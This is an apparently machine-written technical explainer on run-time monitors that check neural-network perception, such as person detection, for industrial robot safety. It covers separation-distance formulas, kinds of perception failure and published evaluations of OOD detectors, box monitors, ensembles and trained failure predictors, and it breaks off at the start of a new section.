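# Run-time monitoring of AI perception in industrial robots

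## What does a perception monitor on an industrial robot do, and which failures must it catch?

Run-time monitoring of AI perception means checking, while a robot works, whether it can safely act on a neural network's interpretation of its sensor data. Industrial robots are programmable machines that handle parts and tools in factories and warehouses. Most are fixed arms, some are wheeled vehicles, and a few are now humanoids. For decades, factories used fences to keep people away from them. Where a fence would obstruct the work, a common substitute is a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever crosses its beam but cannot tell a person from a trolley. A trained neural network using camera or depth data can tell them apart, which is much of the reason for using one near a robot. Such a network is called a perception model, meaning that it turns sensor data into statements about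 the world, such as where a person is.

Perception models make mistakes, and a wrong output usually looks just like a correct one. A run-time monitor is an additional component that checks during operation whether each output is good enough to act on, without access to the correct answer. If an output is not good enough, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot slows, stops or falls back on something simpler. The difficulty of this check depends a good deal on the robot cell.

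### An arm without a fence

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez et al., 2022) describes a system that slows or stops a robot when people come close. A small UR3 arm picks and places objects on a table while people walk around it. A Kinect depth camera, mounted 3.45 m up, points straight down at 4.2 by 3.1 m of floor. A convolutional network, the standard kind of neural network for images, finds people's heads in each frame. A tracking algorithm predicts where a head has gone when the detector loses it, and the depth reading converts its position in the image into a position in the room. The controller then calculates the nearest person's distance from the robot's base. Beyond 1.55 m the arm runs at full speed, and between 0.8 and 1.55 m it runs at half speed. Within 0.8 m it makes a protective stop, halting with the power still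 on and resuming its routine once the person has left.

To test the system, the team filmed 900 frames of people walking about and marked their heads by hand. When the system placed somebody in the stop zone, it was right 99.5% of the time. But it caught only 91.5% of the cases in which somebody was there, mostly because the detector reported nobody at all rather than placing the person in the wrong zone. These figures come from one short laboratory video, so the rate elsewhere could differ. The type of error matters more than the exact rate, because after a missed detection the arm carries on as if the floor were empty and the system reports no fault.

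Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tried the same idea in production. They ran a two-armed soldering robot on a live electric-motor line in South Korea for 5 hours 10 minutes and 108 motors, with no fence, while workers came and went with material. A LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, feeds a network that estimates ten times a second which 5 cm blocks of space contain an obstacle. The robot stops if obstacles fill more than 0.1% of the inner zone, and slows to 70% of normal speed if they do so only in the outer zone. In a replay of data from ten motors, this lengthened production time by about 9% compared with no safety interventions, while a simple rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table lengthened it by 23%. Kim and colleagues call their network a safety monitor,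 but it is a perception model, because it detects obstacles in the workspace and doesn't check another network. A run-time monitor would be a separate component that checks this one. They present the system as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

### What comes out of the network

A typical person detector produces a rectangle for each person, given by its centre, width and height, along with a score. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested four kinds of network beside a robot arm, of which this is the simplest. Software normally discards rectangles whose score falls below a threshold and passes on the rest. A score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97% chance that the network is right.

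In a classifier the score usually comes from a formula named softmax. The network computes a raw number x for each class on its list, and softmax converts these into scores:

score of class i = e^(x_i) ÷ (sum of e^(x_j) over all classes j)

The formula's exponential makes every score positive, and its division makes the scores add up to one. With two classes and raw numbers of 8 and 2, the scores come out at 0.998 and 0.002. The formula does not take into account how often the network has been right before, and it reserves no part of the total for "none of these". In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to read handwritten digits. The network gave about 4,000 of them a score between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. Engineers can rescale the scores to match the network's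 hit rate on a set of test images, but the match lasts only as long as the robot's images resemble that set.

For a missed person the score is no use anyway. If there is no rectangle, there is no score to inspect.

During development, engineers find such errors by comparing the network's output with labels that people have given to the images. Live camera frames on the factory floor have no labels, and Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, treat this absence as part of what run-time monitoring is. It makes a perception monitor different from more familiar machine protection. A speed limiter compares a measured joint speed with a limit, and the measurement is taken as correct. A perception monitor has no equivalent measurement of whether a person is standing by the table. If a reliable one existed, the robot could use it instead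 of the network.

Cheng and colleagues list four errors a detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that does not exist, giving an object the wrong class, and giving it the wrong size. A monitor cannot observe these errors directly, so it has to infer them from symptoms, such as a frame that looks unlike anything in the training data, a person who vanishes between one frame and the next, or a laser echo from floor that the camera network reports as empty. A monitor that relies on these symptoms can raise false alarms and miss real errors.

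### Distance and delay

The usual protective method for an unfenced cell is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot early enough that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The distance this takes comes from a formula in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, now carries the formulas in a normative (binding) annex. Written out in speeds and times, the required separation is:

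S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person could first have been visible to the sensor until the robot starts to brake. T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. The last three terms are allowances: C for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, Z_d for uncertainty about the person's position, and Z_r for uncertainty about the robot's position.

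If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.3 s, the person covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 s before the robot stops. The robot travels 0.10 m before it begins to brake and another 0.15 m while braking. The braking distance is half the robot's speed times its stopping time, a simplification that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also uses. With allowances of 0.2 m, the total is 1.09 m.

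The person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so each additional 0.1 s of delay adds 0.26 m to the required distance between them. If the perception model misses the person and only the monitor's alarm stops the arm, the reaction time runs until the alarm. A monitor that needs three more frames to detect the failure, at ten frames a second, adds 0.3 s and increases the required distance from 1.09 to 1.87 m. Even a monitor that is always right can still be too late if the cell doesn't have enough floor space for the longer distance.

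A reaction time of 0.1 s is also optimistic for some networks. Bricher and Müller measured the longest delay between when the sensor could first detect a person and when the robot had slowed to a safe speed. They also estimated by how much each network could misjudge a person's distance from the camera.

| What the network outputs | Longest delay | Distance a person walks meanwhile | Depth error |
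|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| Rectangle around the body | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The network with the smallest depth error was also the slowest, and its delay added far more distance than its precision removed. The graphics card and the networks are several years old, so newer ones should reduce the delays. The depth errors, which Bricher and Müller attribute largely to the camera, may be harder to reduce.

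These figures cast some doubt on the 0.8 m stop zone in the UR3 cell. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues left out all three allowances, partly because they considered the position uncertainties negligible, whereas Bricher and Müller found errors of 15 to 40 cm with a different camera. Amaya-Mejía's team also measures the 0.8 m from the robot's base, so at full stretch the gripper is only 0.14 m inside the edge of the zone, a gap that a walking person closes in 86 ms. The team compares this with a reaction time of 28 ms and concludes that the arm would react in time, but the arm needs a further 400 ms to stop. The arm never stretches that far in their routine, so the problem does not arise there. Bricher and Müller avoid it by measuring from a box-shaped hull around the whole arm.

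The separation distance is harder to calculate for humanoids. A walking robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride, and the robot may also be walking towards the person. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats the result as a worst-case bound from measured stopping times, not as a certified separation.

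The stop is a safety function, meaning a machine function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers express its reliability as PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL) from a to e, with e the strictest. PL d requires, among other things, a PFH_D between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues arrived at PL c for their small collaborative arm and give PL d as the requirement for a standard industrial robot.

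### Kinds of failure

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research and classifies the kinds of input that can cause a perception model to make errors during operation. It mostly sets aside development faults such as mislabelled training images. Its examples come largely from road traffic, but the categories apply to factories with little change.

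The simplest failure is an error on familiar data, which every network sometimes makes. For example, a network may miss a worker who is standing half behind a pallet, in the usual overalls and light, even though its training set contained many similar scenes. Bricher and Müller found that their body detector missed the person entirely in certain poses, even with a single test subject in a controlled set-up.

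Novel objects belong to none of the classes a network can report. If those classes are person, carton and pallet, any class the network assigns to a new cleaning robot will be wrong. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by not using object classes. Kim and colleagues trained their network to report only whether space is free or occupied, using simulated blocks of random size and motion to represent workers and other obstacles. The network could still make errors on an oddly shaped object.

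In a covariate shift, the content of the scene stays the same while its appearance changes. The cause may be in the sensor, such as a scratched lens or dead pixels, or in the surroundings, such as welding smoke or low sun through a roof light. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from simulation to the factory. Their simulated cell lacked the cables, the hoses, the motors in the gripper and the delay of the real sensor, and a network trained only on simulation tended to detect obstacles in empty space. To counter this, they added less than eight minutes of recordings from the real cell, with nobody in it, to the training data. The error was on the safe side, since it favoured needless stops, but a different shift could just as easily have hidden a person.

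In a semantic shift, an object of a known class has unfamiliar attributes or appears in an unusual situation. The survey's example is a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter coats. In a warehouse, the object might be a cold-store worker in a hooded insulated suit or a fitter lying on his back under a conveyor. Removing image noise or switching to a spare camera may correct a covariate shift caused by a damaged sensor, but a semantic shift needs a different remedy because the image is not faulty.

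An adversarial input is data, or a physical object in front of the camera, that someone has deliberately altered so that the network makes a confident mistake. The survey mentions black lines painted on a road to pass for a lane marking. A factory equivalent would be a printed pattern on a vest that stops the detector from finding the wearer. Such an attack takes intent and access to the site, so many plants will presumably worry about smoke and dirt first. Plants that do face this threat need a separate defence against it, because an input built to fool the network is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor too.

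The press reported one death as a perception failure of this sort, but that explanation is doubtful. On 7 November 2023, at a produce plant in Goseong, South Korea, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers pressed a technician against a conveyor belt and killed him. He had come to check whether the machine was working properly. The Korea Times (2023), relaying a Yonhap news agency report that cited the police, wrote that the robot had apparently failed to tell him from a box. A day later the police gave a different account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), one official described it as "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", and the head of investigations said that the machine was not an AI robot. Its sensors identified boxes, and the man had walked up to it holding a box, which probably set it off. The Star's *An industrial robot crushed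 a worker to death* (2023) adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine. These statements come from the first days of an investigation. If they are right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the danger came from moving the arm on that evidence alone, so a monitor that checked the sensor's output would have found no error.

### Strange images and wrong answers

Apart from errors on familiar data, all of these threats involve inputs that differ from the training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and much of the research on monitors aims to detect them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting them is the wrong goal.

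They define the scope of a network as the set of inputs x for which the network's answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). An ideal monitor accepts every input inside the scope and rejects every input outside it. An OOD detector instead accepts inputs that resemble the training data, so it can reject inputs the network gets right and accept inputs it gets wrong.

A classifier can still label unusual images correctly. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier that was right on 93.7% of a set of small photographs and brightened the photographs step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. The photographs already look unusual at the first step, but a monitor that rejected them all would mostly raise false alarms, because the classifier is still right about four in five. There is also no obvious brightness at which an image starts to count as out-of-distribution.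 The classifier can fail on familiar images too, and it misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

To see how much this matters, the team calculated how many of the network's errors a flawless OOD detector would catch, meaning one that rejects every strange image and accepts every ordinary one. They did this for 27 test sets and two network designs. The detector does best with novel objects, because every answer the network gives for them is wrong by definition, but even there the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The share was smaller for altered and adversarial images.

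The test images were small photographs of animals, vehicles and house numbers, not factory scenes, so the exact percentages will not transfer. If anything, they overstate the detector's performance, because the test sets contain so many strange images. If a camera delivers 10,000 frames, 100 of them strange, and the network errs on all the strange frames and on 1% of the 9,900 ordinary ones, it makes 199 errors. A perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of them. In a well-kept factory, where strange frames are rare, about half the errors or more could come from frames that look normal.

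The list of threats is still useful. Ferreira and colleagues accept the argument (Guérin is a lead author of both works) but want every plausible threat in a monitor's test programme, because a monitor that catches errors well in smoke may do badly with unfamiliar clothing. Engineers can use the categories to decide what to test with and the count of wrong outputs to judge how the monitor did.

The definition of a perception error also needs a tolerance, because no estimate of a person's position is exact. If the distance formula allows for 20 cm of error, an error of 5 cm is harmless but one of 50 cm is not. The person's location matters too. Missing someone at the far end of the hall changes nothing, but missing someone a metre from the robot may injure them. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the hazard analysis of the whole machine to identify the situations in which a perception error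 is dangerous, and then building monitors for those situations. They note that hardly anyone had tried this.

### Where a monitor can look

Both surveys sort monitors by their place in the chain from sensor to output. A monitor on the input compares each frame with normal frames before the network processes it. It suits dirty lenses and bad light, but may miss the network's particular weaknesses because it is independent of the network. A monitor on the internals reads the values in the network's hidden layers, which carry a lot of information about how the network is processing the frame, though Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to read. A monitor on the output can examine the scores or check whether the reported objects move and persist as real ones do. It checks exactly what the robot will act on, but has little of the detail behind it. Some networks also learn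 to estimate their own uncertainty or to withhold an answer, but they must be retrained whenever the monitoring changes. Finally, a monitor can compare the output with another sensor, for instance a laser against a camera. This works for geometric questions, such as whether something is there, but much less well for identifying what it is. Monitors on the input, internals or output depend on the same camera as the perception model, so a single cause such as glare can defeat both the monitor and the model. This is called a common-cause failure. A second sensor can avoid it, but only if the glare does not affect that sensor too.

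## Can a monitor tell from the image or the network that a detection is unreliable?

A monitor that relies only on the robot's own camera and network usually computes a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers typically set the threshold by running the monitor on a separate set of ordinary frames and letting a small share of them, often 5%, trigger an alarm. At ten frames a second, 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average, though the alarms would tend to come in bunches because neighbouring frames look alike. Most published tests of these scores use everyday photographs or road scenes, so they are a better guide to how the methods behave than to how often the methods would fail in a robot cell.

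### Checks on the image

The scores that need the least computing describe the image itself. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind in aviation, on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is how varied the pixel values are. The team fitted a curve to the distribution of each property over the training images and marked off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values falls in the extremes. This needs very little computing and can finish before the network starts.

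The network made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, but only about a fifth of those contained an error, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. The monitor did better when the team artificially damaged the images. Under medium defocus blur, the network failed on 42% of the images, and the monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. But it also rejected nearly every image with light random noise, although the network still got 68% of those right. A medium blur like frosted glass almost doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, yet the monitor caught fewer than one in six of the errors, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties it checks. Changes in content are even harder for such a monitor to detect, since a worker in unfamiliar clothing may not change the brightness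 of the image at all.

An autoencoder is more sensitive to content. This is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. If it has learned only from normal images, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

error = average over all pixels of (original value − rebuilt value)²

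Engineers set the threshold for reconstruction error during training, and the autoencoder then has to run on every frame as a second network. Ferreira and colleagues expect this method to notice changes of content more often than simple image statistics do, but they note that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the autoencoder may rebuild a scene perfectly while the detector misses the person in it. Averaging the error over the whole image adds to the problem, because a distant worker may fill only 1% of the pixels.

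### Distance in feature space

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called features. To compute a distance score, a monitor stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new frame's features are from them.

The simplest version checks each feature separately and raises an alarm if one lies more than, say, three standard deviations from its average. Cheng and colleagues explain why this is not enough: two values can each be normal while their combination is not. The Mahalanobis distance takes the combination into account:

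distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new frame, μ is the average list over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A frame with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1. A frame with 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. In a classifier, the monitor calculates the distance to each class and uses the smallest.

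Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, adapted three other scores to YOLOv8, a widely used object detector:

- KNN (k-nearest neighbours) stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from the new frame to the fifth-closest of them.
- ViM finds the 100 directions in which the training features vary most and measures how much of the new frame's features lies outside those directions.
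- GRAM records the range of the correlations between the channels of a layer and checks whether the new frame stays within it.

Mahalanobis distance and ViM need little computation and memory because they store only a few averages and matrices. KNN has to store features from possibly tens of thousands of images and search them for each frame. Some scores use the network's gradients instead. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies one to estimates of a worker's pose.

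All of these scores depend on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had not needed to learn the features that separate cats from dogs, so it represented the dogs much like cats. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen bad image than to a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

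The team also found that most features only add noise to the distance. Keeping just the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the strange images, and the directions that worked best for one kind of strange image made the score worse for others. Tuning a plant's monitor on pictures of welding smoke could therefore make it worse at noticing unfamiliar clothing.

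### Recorded activation patterns

Another family of monitors records which neurons respond to the training data. In the first version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the monitor looks at each neuron in a layer and writes a 1 if the neuron's value is above zero and a 0 otherwise, so four neurons might give the pattern 1011. The monitor stores all the patterns from the training data and raises an alarm if a new frame's pattern differs from every stored one in more than a chosen number of positions. It keeps the patterns in a compact data structure, so the time needed to check a frame grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

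A box monitor keeps more detail. It stores the smallest and largest values each neuron takes on the training data, widens this range by a small margin, and raises an alarm if a new value falls outside it. A single box can enclose large regions that contain no training data, so some versions cluster the data first and build a box around each cluster. A wider margin reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more errors.

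Dario and colleagues built a box monitor for their runway detector, using only values from correct detections. On the ordinary images, 38% of the frames it rejected contained an error, compared with 21% of those the image check rejected. It missed four-fifths of the errors. Under the heaviest random noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the box monitor caught only about 6% of these failures. One likely reason is that it reads the values for the rectangles the detector reports, so it has no values to check for an object the detector overlooks.

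The team also combined the two monitors with a check that the aircraft was in the intended position for landing. Together, the three caught about half of the network's errors on ordinary images, but they needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this rejection rate too high for safety-critical use.

### Dropout and ensembles

Uncertainty methods ask for several answers instead of one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. A dropout monitor leaves it on during operation and runs the same frame through the network several times, each time with different neurons missing. An ensemble gets its different answers from several separately trained networks. In both cases the monitor can average the class scores and calculate their entropy:

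H = −(sum over classes i of p_i × log p_i)

where p_i is the average score of class i. If two networks both score a detection at 0.998 for "person" and 0.002 for "pallet", H is 0.014. If one gives "person" 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and H is 0.69, the highest possible value for two classes. For rectangles, the monitor can measure how far their positions scatter. Either way, engineers choose a limit from held-out data.

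Every additional answer takes time or hardware. If a network takes 30 ms per frame, ten runs in sequence take 300 ms. If a person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, the extra 270 ms adds 0.70 m to the required separation distance. Running the copies in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires a larger processor. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems, but they expect further research to change this.

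The main weakness is that the runs can agree and be wrong, which faster hardware would not fix. If all ten runs miss a person, there is no disagreement to measure. Confidence scores from a single run can also fail to reveal a missed object. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) treated a low score for a LiDAR-based road-vehicle detector's highest-scoring detection as a warning that it had missed an object. The AUROC was 0.436, worse than guessing. They suggest that frames with missed objects tended to be crowded, so they also contained more objects that the detector had found with high confidence.

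### Comparing a window of recent data

Some changes only become clear over many frames. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, collect a window of recent data and compare its distribution with that of the training data. One of their measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = largest value over x of |F_train(x) − F_recent(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If 30% of the training frames but 75% of the recent ones have a brightness of 80 or less, the distance D between the two sets is at least 0.45. The method can calculate this distance for each input feature. Engineers convert the distance into an estimate of the network's current accuracy and set the lowest acceptable accuracy. The system continues if the estimate meets that minimum, and collects more data if it has too little to make an estimate. If the estimate is below the minimum, a human operator or another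 controller takes over.

The comparison takes little computation, but the accuracy estimates can be far off. Aslansefat and colleagues tested them on artificial sets of points and simulated network traffic, not on images. In one artificial test, the estimate from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was too high for the one classifier that should have caused concern. It was 77% for this simple classifier, whose true accuracy averaged 59% and fell as low as 51%. For four better classifiers the estimate was about 93%, although even their lowest true accuracies were above 97%.

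The window also makes the method slow. In one demonstration it held 1,500 samples, which a camera running at ten frames a second would take two and a half minutes to collect. If the detector misses a worker for one second, that affects only ten of those samples and barely changes the distribution. SafeML could reveal a lens that is slowly getting dirty or a seasonal change in light, and so prompt maintenance, but it cannot be relied on to trigger a protective stop.

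### Learning from the detector's own mistakes

Because an unusual input and a wrong output are different things, some researchers train the monitor on errors directly. They run the perception model on labelled images, record where it fails, and train a second network to recognise the circumstances. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, describe a process for this, developed mainly at the University of York:

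1. Engineers list the conditions that could degrade the images and write a formula to imitate each one. For haze, each new pixel is (1 − ε) × the old pixel + ε × the haze colour, where ε runs from 0 to 1.
2. They apply the formulas to a set of clean images at several strengths and in every combination, which gives one degraded dataset per combination.
3. They measure the perception model's accuracy on each dataset.
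4. They give each dataset a safety level, using accuracy limits from the safety analysis of the whole machine.
5. They pool the images and divide them into training and test sets.
6. They train a monitor to predict the safety level from the image alone.
7. They test the monitor on the images they held back.

The team tested this on a road-traffic example, a network that reads speed-limit signs. The network read 98% of 4,110 clean images correctly. Combining five strengths of haze with five of blur gave 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. The network's accuracy on a dataset placed it in one of three levels. Above 70% the vehicle could drive normally, between 40% and 70% it had to limit its speed, and below 40% it had to stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen datasets fell into the first level, seven into the second and three into the third. The monitor chose the correct level for 92%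 of the test images.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored about 60%. The team also shuffled the degraded images before splitting them, so the training and test sets contained versions of the same photographs, altered with the same few strengths of haze and blur. The result shows that a network can recognise degrees of haze and blur it was trained on. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a first demonstration and note that real disturbances, unlike theirs, are rarely uniform across an image.

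Another limitation is that the labels apply to whole datasets. An image counts as "normal" if the sign reader gets at least 70% of that image's dataset right, even if it misreads the sign in that image. The monitor therefore learns to assess the conditions, not the individual answer. In a robot cell, it could learn that welding smoke has become too thick for the person detector to work well, but in clear air it would not flag a frame where the detector misses someone.

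*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) extended a similar idea to a person detector. The researchers degraded photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, in 17 ways. Their monitor reads the detector's features for one image and estimates, for every score threshold, what share of people the detector finds in similar conditions and how many false reports it makes. The robot could use this estimate to adjust the detector instead of stopping. The best threshold was about 0.27 on clean images but about 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones, so keeping the clean-image threshold would discard many correct detections on pixelated images.

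Adjusting the threshold for each image raised the F1 score, which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct, from 0.641 to 0.660. The best fixed threshold for each condition, chosen using the correct answers, would have given 0.662, so the monitor achieved nearly all of a small possible gain. In bad conditions, the detector misses many people at any useful threshold. Like the York monitor, this one estimates a rate for the conditions and cannot identify the frames in which the detector missed a person.

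To learn to judge single frames, a monitor needs a label for each frame. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) ran two object detectors on driving images not used to train them, and labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object. They trained a small network to predict this label from features in four of the detector's layers. The network adds less than a millisecond per frame. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the detector and the dataset, and at the chosen thresholds it failed to flag 3% to 21% of the error frames.

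Yatbaz and colleagues show more clearly how many false alarms a monitor can raise when it is set to catch nearly all errors. They trained a monitor on summaries of a LiDAR detector's features, such as the average and maximum of each channel. Its AUROC was 0.686 with a single frame and 0.704 with a sequence of four. The trained part takes 0.16 ms on an ordinary processor, and calculating the summaries takes less than another millisecond on a graphics card. But when the monitor was set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the good frames. About 153 of every 1,000 frames contained a miss. The monitor would catch 145 of these and raise some 640 false alarms, so a robot that stopped at each alarm would stop on more than three-quarters of all frames.

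### Comparing the detector with a general vision model

Zimmermann and colleagues also train on misses but add a second network. Their method, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), uses DINO, a general vision model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. YOLOv8 has learned to find particular objects, whereas DINO summarises the whole scene. The idea is that YOLOv8 is probably reliable when its features fit DINO's summary, and probably unreliable otherwise.

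For each image, KGFP takes YOLOv8's features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and a list of 768 numbers from DINO. A fusion network combines the three scales and lets them draw on the DINO numbers. Two further networks, the encoders, then reduce the YOLOv8 side and the DINO side to 64 numbers each. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

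where a is the list from the YOLOv8 side and b is the one from the DINO side. A value near 1 means that they point the same way. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a cosine near 0, so the designers expected unfamiliar input to produce a warning by default.

YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged during training. The fusion network and the encoders learn from images labelled "safe" if YOLOv8 found every person and "unsafe" if it missed at least one. A person counts as found if a reported rectangle overlaps the correct one enough. In operation, the monitor accepts images that score above 0.843 and rejects the rest, without altering YOLOv8's output. The team chose this threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the safe images in a validation set.

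The main test used 2,693 COCO photographs containing 10,777 people. The team then applied the same threshold to six other collections of images: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the accepted images.

| Monitor | COCO photographs | Average of six other styles | Bad weather only |
|---|---|---|---|
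| None (every image accepted) | 64.3 | 29.1 | 66.1 |
| GRAM | 65.4 | 29.8 | 67.8 |
| KNN | 65.1 | 32.8 | 68.3 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 32.4 | 67.3 |
| DINO features only, trained on misses | 69.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 34.2 | 71.4 |

The improvement is large on ordinary photographs. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted. Even if KGFP accepted every image in which YOLOv8 found somebody, those images contained at most about 1,270 of the roughly 3,850 people that YOLOv8 missed in the test set. KGFP must therefore have rejected the images containing at least two-thirds of the missed people. The 15.5% missed in the accepted images is still far too many for a protective stop to rely on these detections.

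How much work the robot would lose is unknown, because the 5% rejection rate covers only safe images and Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images KGFP rejected. They also trained KGFP and set its threshold on photographs from the collection that YOLOv8 had learned from, a problem that Keser and Knoll avoided. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it has seen before, so the share of safe images that KGFP rejects in new data may not be 5%.

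Crowds may account for part of the improvement. COCO photographs with people show four of them on average. Even if YOLOv8 had the same 64.3% chance of finding each person, it would find everyone in 64% of the images with one person but in only 11% of those with five. People in crowds are also often small and half hidden. A monitor could therefore do fairly well just by recognising crowded scenes, and the team did not compare KGFP with a monitor that counts people. In a robot cell with one or two workers, recognising crowds would help little.

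KGFP loses most of its advantage on the other styles. It raised the average from 29.1% to 34.2%, only 1.4 points more than KNN, and both KNN and ViM did better on sketches. The paper's conclusion nevertheless reports 85% on "both ID [in-distribution] data and novel visual domains", which contradicts its own results. The results also contradict the expectation that unfamiliar input would produce a warning by default, since YOLOv8 had found just 11.9% of the people in the tattoo images that KGFP accepted.

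Cartoons and tattoos are not typical of a factory. The weather images are probably the closest match to smoke or dust, and on them the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. KGFP's score held up better than its threshold, still reaching an AUROC of 0.803 across the six styles. A plant might therefore get better results by resetting the threshold with its own labelled images, but nobody has yet reported such a trial.

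KGFP has to run DINO as well as YOLOv8 on each image it checks. Zimmermann and colleagues call the overhead significant but did not measure the delay. They suggest checking only some frames. If the monitor checked every fifth frame at ten frames a second, a failure could go unchecked for another 0.4 s, which would add just over a metre to the separation distance at an approach speed of 2.6 m/s.

### Unusual frames and missed people

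On the ordinary COCO photographs, the three OOD methods were barely better than chance at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543. KGFP reached 0.929. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because KGFP learned from examples of missed people, while the OOD methods learned only from images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. But the labels do not explain the whole gap. A monitor that used the same labels with only DINO's features raised the share of people found to just 69.1%, so YOLOv8's features must contribute substantially. The angle between the two lists seems to matter much less. When the team replaced it with an ordinary classifier, the share fell by less than a percentage point, to 83.7%.

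The weak OOD results are expected if Guérin and colleagues are right. When a detector misses a worker who is half hidden behind a pallet, almost everything in the frame is familiar, so a score that measures unfamiliarity tends to stay low. In the six unusual styles, where strange images and errors occur together more often, KNN's AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.689. The road data of Yatbaz and colleagues support the same conclusion less strongly. A nearest-neighbour score reached 0.617, against 0.679 for a monitor trained on misses with the same full set of single-frame features. An OOD score is therefore a reasonable way to notice smoke or a failing camera, but a normal score is almost no evidence that the detector has found everyone.

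Training a monitor on missed detections requires many examples of them, but a good detector in a well-kept factory produces few. Yatbaz and colleagues trained their monitor on 3,040 frames with missed objects. If a person detector failed in 1% of frames, a plant would have to label about 300,000 frames to collect as many. Degrading images artificially, as the York team did, produces errors much more easily, but only from conditions that the engineers thought to imitate.

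## Can a monitor catch errors by checking outputs against physical rules or a second sensor?

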